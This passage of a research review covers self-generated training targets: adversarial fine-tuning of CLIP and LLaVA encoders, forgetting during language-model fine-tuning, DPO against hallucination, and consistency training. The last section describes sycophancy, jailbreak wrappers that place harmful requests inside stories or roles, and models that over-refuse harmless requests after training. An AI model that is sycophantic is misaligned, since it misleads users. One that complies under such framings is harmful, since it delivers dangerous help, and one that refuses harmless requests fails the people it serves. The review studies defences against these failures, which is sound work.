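The "2B" captions came from a model with about a quarter as many parameters. They matched the photographs about as well as the larger model's captions, as measured by CLIP, but were shorter. Waseda and colleagues conclude that captions mentioning more visual features improve robustness.

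Their experiments with edited captions gave less consistent results. Removing adjectives and adverbs lowered average robustness from 25.8% to 24.3%, which they take as evidence that descriptive words matter. But keeping only the nouns, which also removes adjectives and adverbs, gave 25.6%. These two results conflict, and differences of a point or so may just be noise from training. The larger patterns are more reliable. Removing the nouns lowered robustness the most, to 23.2%, yet even those captions did about as well as class names. Shuffling the words gave 24.0%, still above FARE. Most of the benefit seems to come from mentioning many things in the picture, with less from fluent description.

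On the larger CLIP encoder that LLaVA uses, QT-AFT averaged 57.2% on clean images from 12 datasets, ahead of FARE's 54.5%, but 24.7% under attack, behind FARE's 25.5%. The reversal comes from PCAM, a dataset of tissue scans in two classes. FARE scored exactly 48.0% on it with and without an attack, as a model would if it gave every scan the same answer. Without PCAM, QT-AFT averages 24.3% under attack and FARE 23.5%, and QT-AFT's lead on the smaller encoder grows from 3.4 to 3.9 points. So the captions probably did help under attack at both sizes, but by less than a point on the encoder LLaVA uses.

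QT-AFT is weaker evidence on target mismatch because CLIP only learns which of InternVL's captions belongs to which image, not how to write them. The captions' length and phrasing therefore can't influence a language model as they would in AdPO. These results show that another model's text can contribute useful content when its style does little harm.

### Captions from people

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, tried nearly the same combination with human captions. Their method, DAFT, trains the encoder on COCO, using FARE's distance and a loss based on COCO's captions. For each attacked image, the loss compares its own caption, $t^{+}$, with $t^{-}$, the caption in the batch that looks most similar to the attacked image but belongs to a different one:

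$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sem}} = \max\big(\cos(\phi(x+\delta), \psi(t^{-})) - \cos(\phi(x+\delta), \psi(t^{+})) + 0.2,\; 0\big)$$

The loss is zero once the right caption leads by 0.2. The full loss adds half of FARE's distance.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues retrained the competing methods on COCO too, which removes the choice of photographs as an explanation. They also trained with each half of the loss alone. These are average scores under attack at 2/255:

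| Training target | Zero-shot classification | Captions from LLaVA (CIDEr) | Questions answered by LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human captions only | 33.7 | 30.1 | 24.2 |
| Original features only (FARE) | 37.7 | 39.2 | 29.0 |
| Both (DAFT) | 38.9 | 41.5 | 30.1 |

The self-generated target did better than human captions on every measure, including by 9 points on captioning. Adding human captions to that target raised scores by another 1 to 2 points. On clean images, DAFT scored slightly below FARE, with 80.8 against 82.7 on captioning.

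That small gain depends on the details of the loss. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared each image with all the other captions in the batch, as QT-AFT does, captioning stayed at 41.2 but classification fell to 35.2, below features alone. Two variants with a second wrong caption scored 36.3 and 34.0 on captioning, also below features alone. The scores also depended on the relative weight of the loss's two halves, and the paper's main scores come from the best setting in that search, so some of the lead may come from tuning.

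Another variant used the least similar caption as the wrong one. It scored 0.2 on classification and 6.7 on captioning, hardly better than an undefended model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues explain that the caption loss becomes too easy, so the encoder stops learning from it. But FARE alone scored 37.7 and 39.2, so its half of the loss should still have worked. Either it was missing from that run or something else went wrong.

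They also report that replacing the captions with class names, while keeping the original features, lowers the three scores to 26.5, 26.3 and 25.9. This conflicts with Waseda and colleagues' finding that class names slightly improve FARE. The three scores are also identical to the averages the paper gives elsewhere for PMG-AFT, an earlier method that matches the original model's predictions instead of its features. If these scores are really PMG-AFT's, they are not evidence that captions work better than class names.

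### Existing captions and answers on a much larger scale

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang and colleagues start from the view that the training set is the problem. TeCoA and FARE briefly adjust a finished encoder on ImageNet, whereas *Double Visual Defense* uses attacked images throughout CLIP's pre-training on DataComp-1B, a web collection. The targets are the mixed web and model-written captions mentioned earlier. Wang and colleagues first train the text encoder on clean images, then freeze it to give the attacked images a stable target. To save computation, they begin training with small images and two-step attacks, and end with larger images and four-step attacks.

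The resulting encoder, ΔCLIP, was trained without a self-generated target. At 4/255, it reached 60.0% on ImageNet, compared with 42.5% for TeCoA and 35.4% for FARE. On ObjectNet, the scores were 42.9%, 13.1% and 9.7%, respectively. Wang and colleagues report a gain of about 70 points on car models, a category where TeCoA's list of class names had especially hurt performance.

It did require far more data and a larger encoder that takes larger images, so the comparison doesn't show which source of text works best. The claim of "little-to-no cost" on clean images is also overstated. ΔCLIP scored 63.3% on ObjectNet, while the original CLIP scored 71.7% at the same image size. But an undefended CLIP trained on a different web collection scored only 59.9%, so some of that gap may come from the pre-training data rather than the defence.

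The second half of the defence trains LLaVA to answer questions about attacked images, using the answers in an instruction-tuning dataset as targets and the usual adversarial cross-entropy as the loss. Unlike the contrastive losses, this one teaches the model to reproduce the wording of its targets, so target mismatch could matter here. LLaVA's standard instruction data mix human answers with text generated by GPT-4. If Wang and colleagues used them, their targets came from both sources.

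Double Visual Defense reports that its finished model is more robust than earlier defences by about 30% in captioning and 20% in question answering, apparently meaning percentage points. Most of the improvement could come from ΔCLIP, the paper's adversarially trained CLIP model, but also training LLaVA on attacked images made it more robust than using ΔCLIP's encoder alone, especially under strong attacks.

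The same training on a LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder produced, in the paper's words, "a completely crashed model", probably because LLaVA's instruction tuning normally leaves the encoder frozen. The attack could then corrupt the image features before they reached the language model, which would have to produce the right answer from those corrupted features whatever labels were used in training. AdPO avoids this problem by training the encoder.

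### Which comparisons isolate the source of the target?

The results below come from different test sets and, in some rows, different sizes of CLIP, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Target for the attacked image | Source of the target | Training data | Trained part | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | Class name | People | ImageNet | Image encoder | 43.6% on 13 datasets at 2/255 (FARE 43.1%) |
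| FARE | Features of the clean image | Frozen copy of the encoder | ImageNet, no labels | Image encoder | 33.2 in LLaVA at 2/255 (TeCoA 28.3) |
| QT-AFT | Features and caption | Frozen copy; InternVL | ImageNet | Image encoder | 25.8% on 16 datasets at 4/255 (FARE 22.4%) |
| DAFT | Features and caption | Frozen copy; people | COCO | Image encoder | 41.5 for LLaVA's captions at 2/255 (FARE 39.2) |
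| ΔCLIP | Caption | Web authors; a captioning model | DataComp-1B | Image encoder, from scratch | 60.0% on ImageNet at 4/255 (FARE 35.4%) |
| Δ²LLaVA | Answer to an instruction | Existing dataset | Instruction data | LLaVA, with ΔCLIP's encoder | About 30 points above earlier defences in captioning |

TeCoA uses human labels and FARE uses self-generated ones, but they also differ in their loss and attack. TeCoA's loss is based on a choice among class names, while FARE's is a distance between features, and the attack changes to match. To isolate the effect of the label source, an experimenter could keep TeCoA's loss and replace each human label with the class name that a frozen CLIP picks for the clean image. Judging by CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, about a quarter of the labels would then be wrong. The damage to other categories would probably remain, because training would still use a fixed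 list of class names.

PMG-AFT, from *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024), comes closest to this. It keeps the human class names and adds a term that pulls the encoder's predictions towards the frozen original's. In Waseda and colleagues' tests, it was 1.8 points more robust than TeCoA outside ImageNet, with no gain on clean images. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' tests, it was 0.4 points less robust. A self-generated target limited to the same class names therefore seems to add little, whereas FARE's features, which aren't tied to a list, preserved much more.

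QT-AFT's comparison of captions with class names uses the same photographs and feature target for both. It changes the source of the text, but also how detailed the text is and which wrong texts the loss compares it with. QT-AFT's comparison of two captioning models is better controlled because only the captions differ, but both sets of captions come from models other than the one being trained. DAFT's comparison of captions alone with features alone does compare a human source with a self-generated one on the same photographs. However, the two targets have different forms, and a sentence can't specify an image as fully as a vector of features does.

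The newest methods combine more kinds of training target. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) trains CLIP on attacked images with paired texts, as in its original pre-training. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes that method as combining web texts with the original model's features and predictions. The second paper's own method limits how far the encoder's features may drift, using the original text encoder to set the limit for each image. When a method combines targets, it is hard to tell which one produced a gain. No comparison among these methods changes only whether the captions are the model's own.

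## Does training on a model's own answers cause less shift than training on human answers?

In most language-model experiments, training on a model's own answers changes the model less than training on answers from elsewhere. The difference is large when the model writes new answers during training, but small when it writes them all beforehand. These experiments involve no attacks, so they test only the claim that self-generated labels reduce distribution shift. They also don't test it as directly as they could, because stronger models wrote many of the outside answers.

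### Measuring the shift

Before any training, researchers can check how much probability the starting model gives to the answers in the training set. *MixSD* (2026), a method for teaching language models new facts, uses an average over all the answer tokens:

$$\mathcal{N}(D) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \log p_{\theta_0}(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})$$

Here *D* is the training set, *T* is its total number of answer tokens and θ₀ denotes the starting weights. Many papers instead report $e^{\mathcal{N}(D)}$, called perplexity. MixSD is based on the hypothesis that forgetting grows with the mismatch that $\mathcal{N}(D)$ measures.

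The average includes the entropy of the answers as well as the mismatch, so it can be low simply because the answers are predictable. In the earlier example with "dog", "puppy" and "cat", the average is 1.30 for human labels, 0.80 for labels sampled from the model, and 0.36 for greedy labels. The average is higher for the sampled labels than for the greedy ones, even though only the greedy ones have any mismatch.

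Low perplexity can mislead a developer who is choosing training data. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o and Claude models answer the same questions in several styles, then fine-tuned smaller models on each set of answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, direct answers from Claude had a perplexity of 1.96 for Mistral-7B and led to an accuracy of 59.2%. Step-by-step answers had a higher perplexity, 2.09, but led to 62.7%. Ren and colleagues get a better ranking by showing the model one of its own answers to another question before measuring perplexity, so that answers in a style unlike the model's own score worse.

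After training, researchers can measure how far the model has shifted, usually as the KL divergence between the starting and trained models on inputs from the new task. They can also measure forgetting, which MixSD defines as the rise in the model's loss on reference text that represents what the starting model could already do. Most studies instead use the drop in accuracy on unrelated benchmarks.

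A small mismatch before training does not guarantee a small shift afterwards. Let *d* be the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi_\theta$ the trained one and *q* the distribution that the answers come from, then

$$d(\pi_\theta, \pi_0) \le d(\pi_\theta, q) + d(q, \pi_0)$$

Training on a model's own answers reduces the second distance, the mismatch, but doesn't necessarily reduce the first. The first distance can be large if the model memorises a limited sample of answers instead of learning the distribution they came from.

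*CRISP* (2026), a method for shortening a model's reasoning, uses this kind of argument to explain why it limits forgetting. It trains the model to match what the original model would write if told to be concise, so the mismatch is small wherever that instruction makes little difference to the output.

### Human answers in the model's own words

In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) propose a way to reduce the mismatch between the training answers and the model's own. They show the model a question and its reference answer, and tell it "Using the reference answer as a guide, write your own response." The model's version then replaces the reference answer in the training set. For maths problems, they compare the final results of the two answers and keep the original answer if the results differ.

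Self-distillation fine-tuning is therefore only partly self-labelling, because the model puts the content of a reference answer into its own words. This is meant to remove the part of the gradient that comes from differences in wording and keep the part that corrects the model's errors. The check on maths answers serves the same purpose, since it keeps the reference answer when the model's result is wrong.

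Yang, Pang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on three datasets, once with the original answers and once with the reworded ones. OpenFunctions contains examples of calling software functions, and MagiCoder contains programming examples. The last column shows results from AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares the model's answers to general requests with those of an older model.

| Training data | Function calls | School maths | Programming | AlpacaEval wins |
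|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 | 66.0 |
| OpenFunctions, original | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 | 35.5 |
| OpenFunctions, reworded | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 | 67.7 |
| GSM8K, original | 17.9 | 31.9 | 12.2 | 23.4 |
| GSM8K, reworded | 17.9 | 34.4 | 14.6 | 66.7 |
| MagiCoder, original | 3.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 | 76.5 |
| MagiCoder, reworded | 8.0 | 24.9 | 18.3 | 76.1 |

Rewording improved performance on two of the three tasks being taught and lowered it little, if at all, on the third. It also prevented most of the forgetting caused by the first two datasets. With MagiCoder, however, function calling fell from 19.6 to 8.0 even with reworded answers. Rewording also did less to preserve refusals of harmful requests. Training on GSM8K's original answers lowered the share of safe responses from 99.8% to 82.1%, and rewording brought it back only to 87.1%.

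Training on either kind of answer hardly changed scores on general-knowledge benchmarks, so the original answers seem to have changed how the model responds more than what it knows. GSM8K's solutions are terse, and a model that learns to write tersely may lose comparisons on AlpacaEval without losing any knowledge.

To test whether distribution shift was responsible, Yang, Pang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of original and reworded answers. As the share of reworded answers rose, the trained model's outputs stayed closer to the starting model's, its weights changed less and its benchmark scores improved. The questions and the loss stayed the same, so the experiment comes close to varying only the source of the text. But rewording can also change an answer's length and level of detail, and either could explain some of the effect.

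People wrote the original answers in GSM8K and in Dolly, a set of general instructions, but the model text-davinci-003 wrote those in Alpaca, and GPT-4 wrote most of those in OpenHermes. The pattern was similar for human and model-written answers. Training on Dolly's original answers lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 66.0% to 22.1%, while training on reworded answers lowered it to 57.5% or 61.6%, depending on the rewording prompt. For Alpaca, the win rate was 27.6% with the original answers and 65.1% with the reworded ones.

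Rewording the answers helped less with a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Training it on OpenFunctions lowered its maths score from 81.6% to 77.8% with the original answers and to 79.5% with the reworded ones.

### Why closeness to the starting model should matter

To find a measurement that predicts forgetting, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared fine-tuning on fixed answers with reinforcement learning, in which the model samples its own answers during training and learns from a score for each. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, chemistry and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the old abilities.

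Shenfeld and colleagues built a small image task in which a network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The network had also learnt to classify clothes, and they measured how much of that it forgot. In fine-tuning, the labels followed one arbitrary choice among the correct answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the network could settle on any of them.

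Forgetting followed a single curve for every method when plotted against the KL divergence from the starting network, and that curve accounted for 96% of the variation. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%.

They then constructed labels that were always correct and otherwise as close as possible to the starting network's predictions. Fine-tuning on these fixed labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So the network doesn't have to write the labels itself, as long as they are close to what it would have written. Training a network on its own answers is a convenient way to get such labels when nobody can calculate them directly.

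A short calculation shows why a model's own answers are a good choice. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability *P*, and a developer keeps only its correct answers. The distribution of the kept answers is $q(y) = p(y)/P$ for correct answers and zero for wrong ones, so its divergence from the model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{p(y)/P}{p(y)} = -\log P$$

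Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, among distributions made up entirely of correct answers, the model's own correct answers have the smallest divergence from the model. Correct human answers can match this minimum but not go below it. The minimum is 0.69 if the model is right half the time and 4.6 if it is right 1% of the time, because a model that is rarely right has to change more. The proof uses the divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting, but in the digit task the two directions predicted it almost equally well, at 93% and 96%.

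Unlike fine-tuning, reinforcement learning can also push the model away from wrong answers. To separate this effect from that of training on the model's own answers, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. They found that forgetting depended on the source of the answers rather than on the penalties. Training only on correct answers that the model had just produced, with no penalty for wrong ones, preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. A preference method that penalised wrong answers but took all its answers from outside the model caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning.

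### Answers from before training and answers from during it

The model in that experiment kept producing new answers as it changed. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of having a model write all its answers before training begins. The experiments used Llama and Qwen language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), answering multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown).

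Chen and colleagues trained models on answers from two sources. In one condition, the starting model answered each training question five times. In the other, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model, wrote the answers. Both conditions kept only correct answers and used the same loss, which makes this one of the cleanest available tests of whether the source of the answers matters. Chen and colleagues also compared both conditions with training by GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. For the two smallest models, the table gives the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points, and the KL divergence from the starting model.

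| Model and task | Own answers: drop | Own answers: KL | 70B model's answers: drop | 70B model's answers: KL | GRPO: drop | GRPO: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 6.9 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 61.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 | 39.3 | 28.9 | 48.4 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 | 796.7 | 24.2 | 1254.7 | −0.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 | 25.0 | 6.2 | 47.8 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
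| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 | 3.0 | 11.9 | 9.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 | 896.1 | 29.5 | 846.6 | 0.9 | 34.9 |

Training on the model's own answers shifted it less than training on the larger model's answers in five of the six rows, as expected from the argument about mismatch, but caused less forgetting in only three. The average drop across the rows was 17 points with the model's own answers, 21 points with the larger model's answers and less than 1 point with GRPO. Training on answers the model had written in advance therefore gave only a small part of the protection that reinforcement learning did.

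The table also weakens the case for a link between KL divergence and forgetting. The correlation across all runs was a moderate 0.52, but most of it seems to reflect the large gap between fine-tuning and GRPO. Between the two fine-tuning conditions, the run with lower KL divergence forgot less in only two of the six rows.

Training on the model's own answers shifted it surprisingly far, since those answers closely matched what it already produced, except that wrong ones had been removed. One likely reason is that the answers became outdated as the model changed over two full passes of training. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was also high for these small models. With a lower rate, Chen and colleagues saw less forgetting, but the models didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task even after more passes.

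Generating new answers at the start of each pass solved most of the problem. The two Qwen models tested on IFEval and MMLU were at least about as accurate as when trained on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. The training loss was still ordinary cross-entropy. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit without generating answers at every step.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simulation in which bell curves stand for old and new abilities. When the model has a separate curve for each, training with cross-entropy on fixed data takes probability away from the old curve, while training on the model's own samples leaves it nearly intact. But a model with a single curve forgets slightly more when it trains on its own samples, and a model with two curves also starts to forget if the new target is far enough away.

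Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, reached a similar conclusion about timing but found smaller differences. Their "self-teacher" is the same model given feedback on its attempt, such as an error message or an earlier solution that worked. In their main method, the current model writes a program and the self-teacher supplies the target probabilities for each token. As a baseline, they had the initial self-teacher write complete programs and fine-tuned the model on the successful ones.

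Accuracy on programming problems rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with the main method and to 42.7% with the baseline, which trains on answers written in advance. The average score on unrelated benchmarks fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with the main method and to 41.4 with the baseline, so the baseline caused about twice as much forgetting. But the two averages differ by only 1 point, and the baseline scored slightly higher on IFEval (83.7 against 83.2). The methods also differ in more than when the answers are written, because the baseline learns to reproduce whole programs, while the main method learns a full set of probabilities at each token.

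Hübotter and colleagues also varied how often the teacher's weights changed, while the student always wrote the text. Accuracy was 48.8% with a frozen teacher, and 49.3% and 50.6% with teachers that slowly followed the student. When the teacher was always identical to the current student, accuracy reached only 36.1% and training eventually became unstable. Recent text helps, but the targets for that text should change slowly.

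AdPO also generates new captions during training, which should protect against shift better than captioning every photograph once beforehand. However, developers in the text experiments could check the answers automatically and discard the wrong ones, an advantage AdPO lacks.

### When the labeller knows more than the model in training

*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines self-distillation as training in which the teacher is the same model, an earlier version of it, or the same model with a different input. Using a different input can bring the mismatch back, because a model given the solution to a problem will write a different answer from one that wasn't, even if the two have identical weights.

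Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that self-distillation can harm mathematical reasoning. Performance fell by up to 40% in tests of four language models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the models expressing less uncertainty. A teacher that already has the solution seldom writes "this may be wrong, so let me check". The student learns to write with the same confidence but without the solution, and stops checking its work on problems where checking would have helped.

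Hübotter and colleagues treat shorter reasoning as an advantage. On one chemistry question, the model trained with their method gave the correct answer in 764 tokens, while a GRPO-trained model used 5,549 tokens, wrote "Wait" 25 times and got it wrong. Both papers include Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Instruct, so the choice of model cannot fully explain the disagreement, but the test problems might. Kim and colleagues found that confident answers speed up learning when training covers a narrow range of tasks, but harm performance on unfamiliar problems. Hübotter and colleagues tested scientific reasoning on new questions of the same kinds as the training questions.

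In adversarial training on self-generated captions, the labeller also has extra information, because it is given the clean image while the model in training is given the attacked one. With a perturbation limit of 2/255 this advantage is slight, because the attacked image still shows nearly everything the caption mentions.

### When better answers outweigh the mismatch

A model that learns only from its own answers may miss something an outside answer could teach it. For Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues found that training on answers from the 70B model improved instruction-following by 25.2 points, compared with 18.4 for GRPO. But scores on other tasks fell by 27.8 points, compared with 3.4 for GRPO. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gains were 24.2 points with outside answers and 17.0 with GRPO, and the drops were 5.6 and 0.2. A developer who cared mostly about instruction-following could reasonably accept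 the larger drop for Qwen, but would probably reject it for Llama.

The advantage of outside answers depended on the task. On Countdown, training on the larger model's answers improved Llama-3.1-8B by 25.5 points, while GRPO, which trains the model on its own attempts, improved it by 60.4. A program can check Countdown solutions exactly, so the model gets reliable feedback on its attempts.

Ren and colleagues' experiments suggest that when all the answers are correct, training on answers in a style more familiar to the model helps, but only modestly. Choosing the most familiar style for each task gave an average accuracy of 64.2%, compared with 63.0% for the average style and about 63.5% for the best single style. On API-Bank, which tests the use of software tools, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy ranged from 33.9% to 45.7% depending on the style, but on GSM8K it varied by less than 2 points.

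All of these answers came from other models, but Ren and colleagues also cite earlier research on human text. It found that language models assign higher probabilities to text from other language models than to human text, and proposed this as a reason why synthetic answers often make better training data. If that finding holds, another model's answers can have a smaller target mismatch than human answers, even though both come from outside the model being trained.

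A model most clearly needs outside answers when it lacks the knowledge to produce correct ones itself. A captioning model that cannot tell two breeds of dog apart, for example, will never learn the difference from its own captions, even if training on them causes little shift. Lack of knowledge may also be why token weighting did worst on medical data in Xie and colleagues' tests.

### Preference pairs for vision-language models

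The closest equivalent for vision-language models comes from research on hallucination, which compares preference pairs from different sources rather than self-generated captions with human ones. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that DPO works poorly when the reference model would almost never give the preferred answer. They call an answer on-policy if its probability under the reference model is above some small threshold, whoever wrote it.

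The argument rests on DPO's implicit penalty for moving away from the reference model. If the reference model gives a corrected answer a probability of $e^{-100}$, which is realistic for a long text in an unfamiliar style, raising that probability to 1% would add about 0.9 to the KL divergence, and raising it to 50% would add about 49. Yang, Luo and colleagues call such answers impossible to learn, but this is strictly true only if the starting probability is zero, which a softmax never produces.

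DPO's updates on such an answer also shrink too early. If training raises the answer's probability from $e^{-100}$ to $e^{-50}$ and β is 0.1, the first term inside σ rises from 0 to 5. If nothing else changes, the weight on the update falls from 0.05 to about 0.0007, even though the model still has practically no chance of producing the preferred answer.

Yang, Luo and colleagues' remedy, OPA-DPO, moves the model towards the answers before DPO begins. LLaVA-1.5 first describes the images, and GPT-4V corrects the descriptions with as few changes as possible. LLaVA-1.5 is then fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the corrected descriptions and on reference answers. The reference answers come from an existing preference dataset in which models wrote the text, so human answers play no direct part.

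They measured the share of responses containing a hallucination on AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images with detailed lists of their contents. All the trained models used the same 4,800 examples:

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 27.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 21.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% | 12.8% |

Yang, Luo and colleagues emphasise that fine-tuning on corrected answers before DPO roughly halves the hallucination rate that DPO reaches alone. But this fine-tuning also reduces hallucination by itself. If its main benefit were to make DPO work, DPO should reduce hallucination more after it. That was true for the larger model, where DPO cut the rate by 8.6 points after fine-tuning and 4.3 points without it. For the smaller model, DPO cut the rate by about 12 points either way. The evidence for their explanation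 is therefore mixed, although the combined method clearly works.

OPA-DPO also ends up much further from the original model. On 200 heavily corrected answers, the average KL divergence per token for the 7B model was 0.371 after the full method and 0.039 after DPO alone. OPA-DPO moves the model toward the training data, rather than using self-generated labels that are already close to the model. The larger shift here came with fewer hallucinations, presumably because much of the shift corrected errors.

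RLAIF-V, another method in their comparison, is closer to self-labelling. The model being trained writes both answers in each pair, and a stronger model, LLaVA-NeXT, judges which has fewer hallucinations. RLAIF-V lowered the AMBER rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B from 34.7% to 16.2%. POVID, which pairs a reference answer with a version containing invented errors, used slightly more data and reached only 34.3%. HA-DPO, whose preferred answers contain corrections by GPT-4, scored 35.6% with fewer than half as many examples. This fits the idea that a model learns best from its own answers, but the methods also differ in who judged the answers and how. Yang, Luo and colleagues point out that RLAIF-V also has difficulty with a hallucination that appears in both answers, since neither choice would remove it.

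Two other results in the same comparison suggest that on-policy data isn't always better. LLaVA-RLHF, which samples new answers during reinforcement learning, raised the 7B model's hallucination rate from 34.7% to 46.6%, perhaps because its reward was unreliable. For the 13B model, HSA-DPO used preferred answers that GPT-4 or GPT-4V had corrected, without first moving the model towards the corrections, and reached a rate of 13.4%, almost as low as OPA-DPO's 12.8%.

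Some of the improvement also comes from the models mentioning fewer objects. The share of AMBER's listed objects that the 7B model mentioned fell from 51.6% to 47.9% with OPA-DPO and to 50.4% with RLAIF-V. A model that mentions fewer objects makes fewer false statements, but its captions would also be less informative targets for adversarial training.

Work on vision-language models has since begun to use on-policy distillation, in which the student trains on text it wrote itself but a teacher supplies the target for each token. *Self-Supervised Visual On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites the example of VOLD, which uses this method to transfer reasoning from a text-only language model.

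*CUSE* (2026) trains a vision-language model to stop revealing selected sensitive information. The student and teacher start from the same original model, but the teacher also gets instructions about what to withhold. The student answers in its current state, and the teacher corrects each token. The case for using current answers is that the student's behaviour changes during training. Once it stops revealing the information in one way, it may start revealing it in another, which answers written beforehand would not cover.

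## Do a model's own answers help against adversarial text prompts?

Consistency training applies the idea behind AdPO to text. A model answers a plain prompt, then learns to give the same answer when the prompt also contains text meant to change that answer. This makes language models much harder to mislead. Researchers have also compared consistency training on a model's own answers with consistency training on another model's answers, with mixed results. None of these comparisons includes answers written by people.

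The added text is called a wrapper. Some wrappers include the user's preference for a particular wrong answer, which can cause sycophancy, where the model agrees with the user at the expense of the truth. Others are jailbreaks, which place a harmful request inside a story, role or other frame so that the model complies when it would normally refuse.

### Matching the answer or the activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two methods on four open Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, all made by Google. Let $x$ be the plain prompt, $\tilde{x}$ the wrapped one and $\theta_0$ the model's initial weights. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the initial model writes an answer *y* to the plain prompt. One pass of ordinary fine-tuning then minimises

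$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCT}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)$$

This is AdPO's caption loss without the probability weighting, with a frozen copy as the labeller.

Activation consistency training (ACT) uses no answers at all. It compares the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes at each layer *l* and token position *t*:

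$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde{x}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

FARE uses a similar method for images. Irpan and colleagues compare activations only over the shared text at the end of both prompts, because training on every position was unstable.

They first checked whether matching activations could work in principle. When they copied the plain prompt's activations into Gemma 2 2B as it processed the wrapped prompt, the model resisted the user's suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%.

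After training, ACT and BCT scored within 2.5 points of each other on sycophancy for every model. BCT did better against jailbreaks. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cut the success rate on one set of jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT cut it only to 52.2%. But BCT also made Flash refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. Flash answered 93.8% of these before training, 75.5% after BCT and 88.3% after ACT.

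Irpan and colleagues also tried DPO, using the model's answer to the plain prompt as the preferred answer and its answer to the wrapped prompt as the rejected one. This was the best method against sycophancy on the smallest model, but on Flash it lowered resistance from 86.0% to 73.0%. Self-generated labels therefore do not guarantee an improvement.

### Fresh answers and stale ones

Developers often reuse training answers that an older model wrote. Irpan and colleagues call these other-model labels stale, as opposed to fresh, self-generated labels, and expect them to cause two problems. The first is specification staleness, where the answers follow guidelines that the developer has since changed. The second is capability staleness, where a weaker model wrote the answers and training on them makes the newer model worse in unrelated areas.

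For sycophancy, the stale answers came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The training questions were multiple-choice, and the test used MMLU. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and its accuracy on the same questions when the suggestion was removed.

| Model | Avoided: untrained | Avoided: stale answers | Avoided: own answers | MMLU: untrained | MMLU: stale answers | MMLU: own answers |
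|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.8 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 70.3 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 64.0 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 73.0 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 79.7 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 81.4 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 66.4 | 89.1 |

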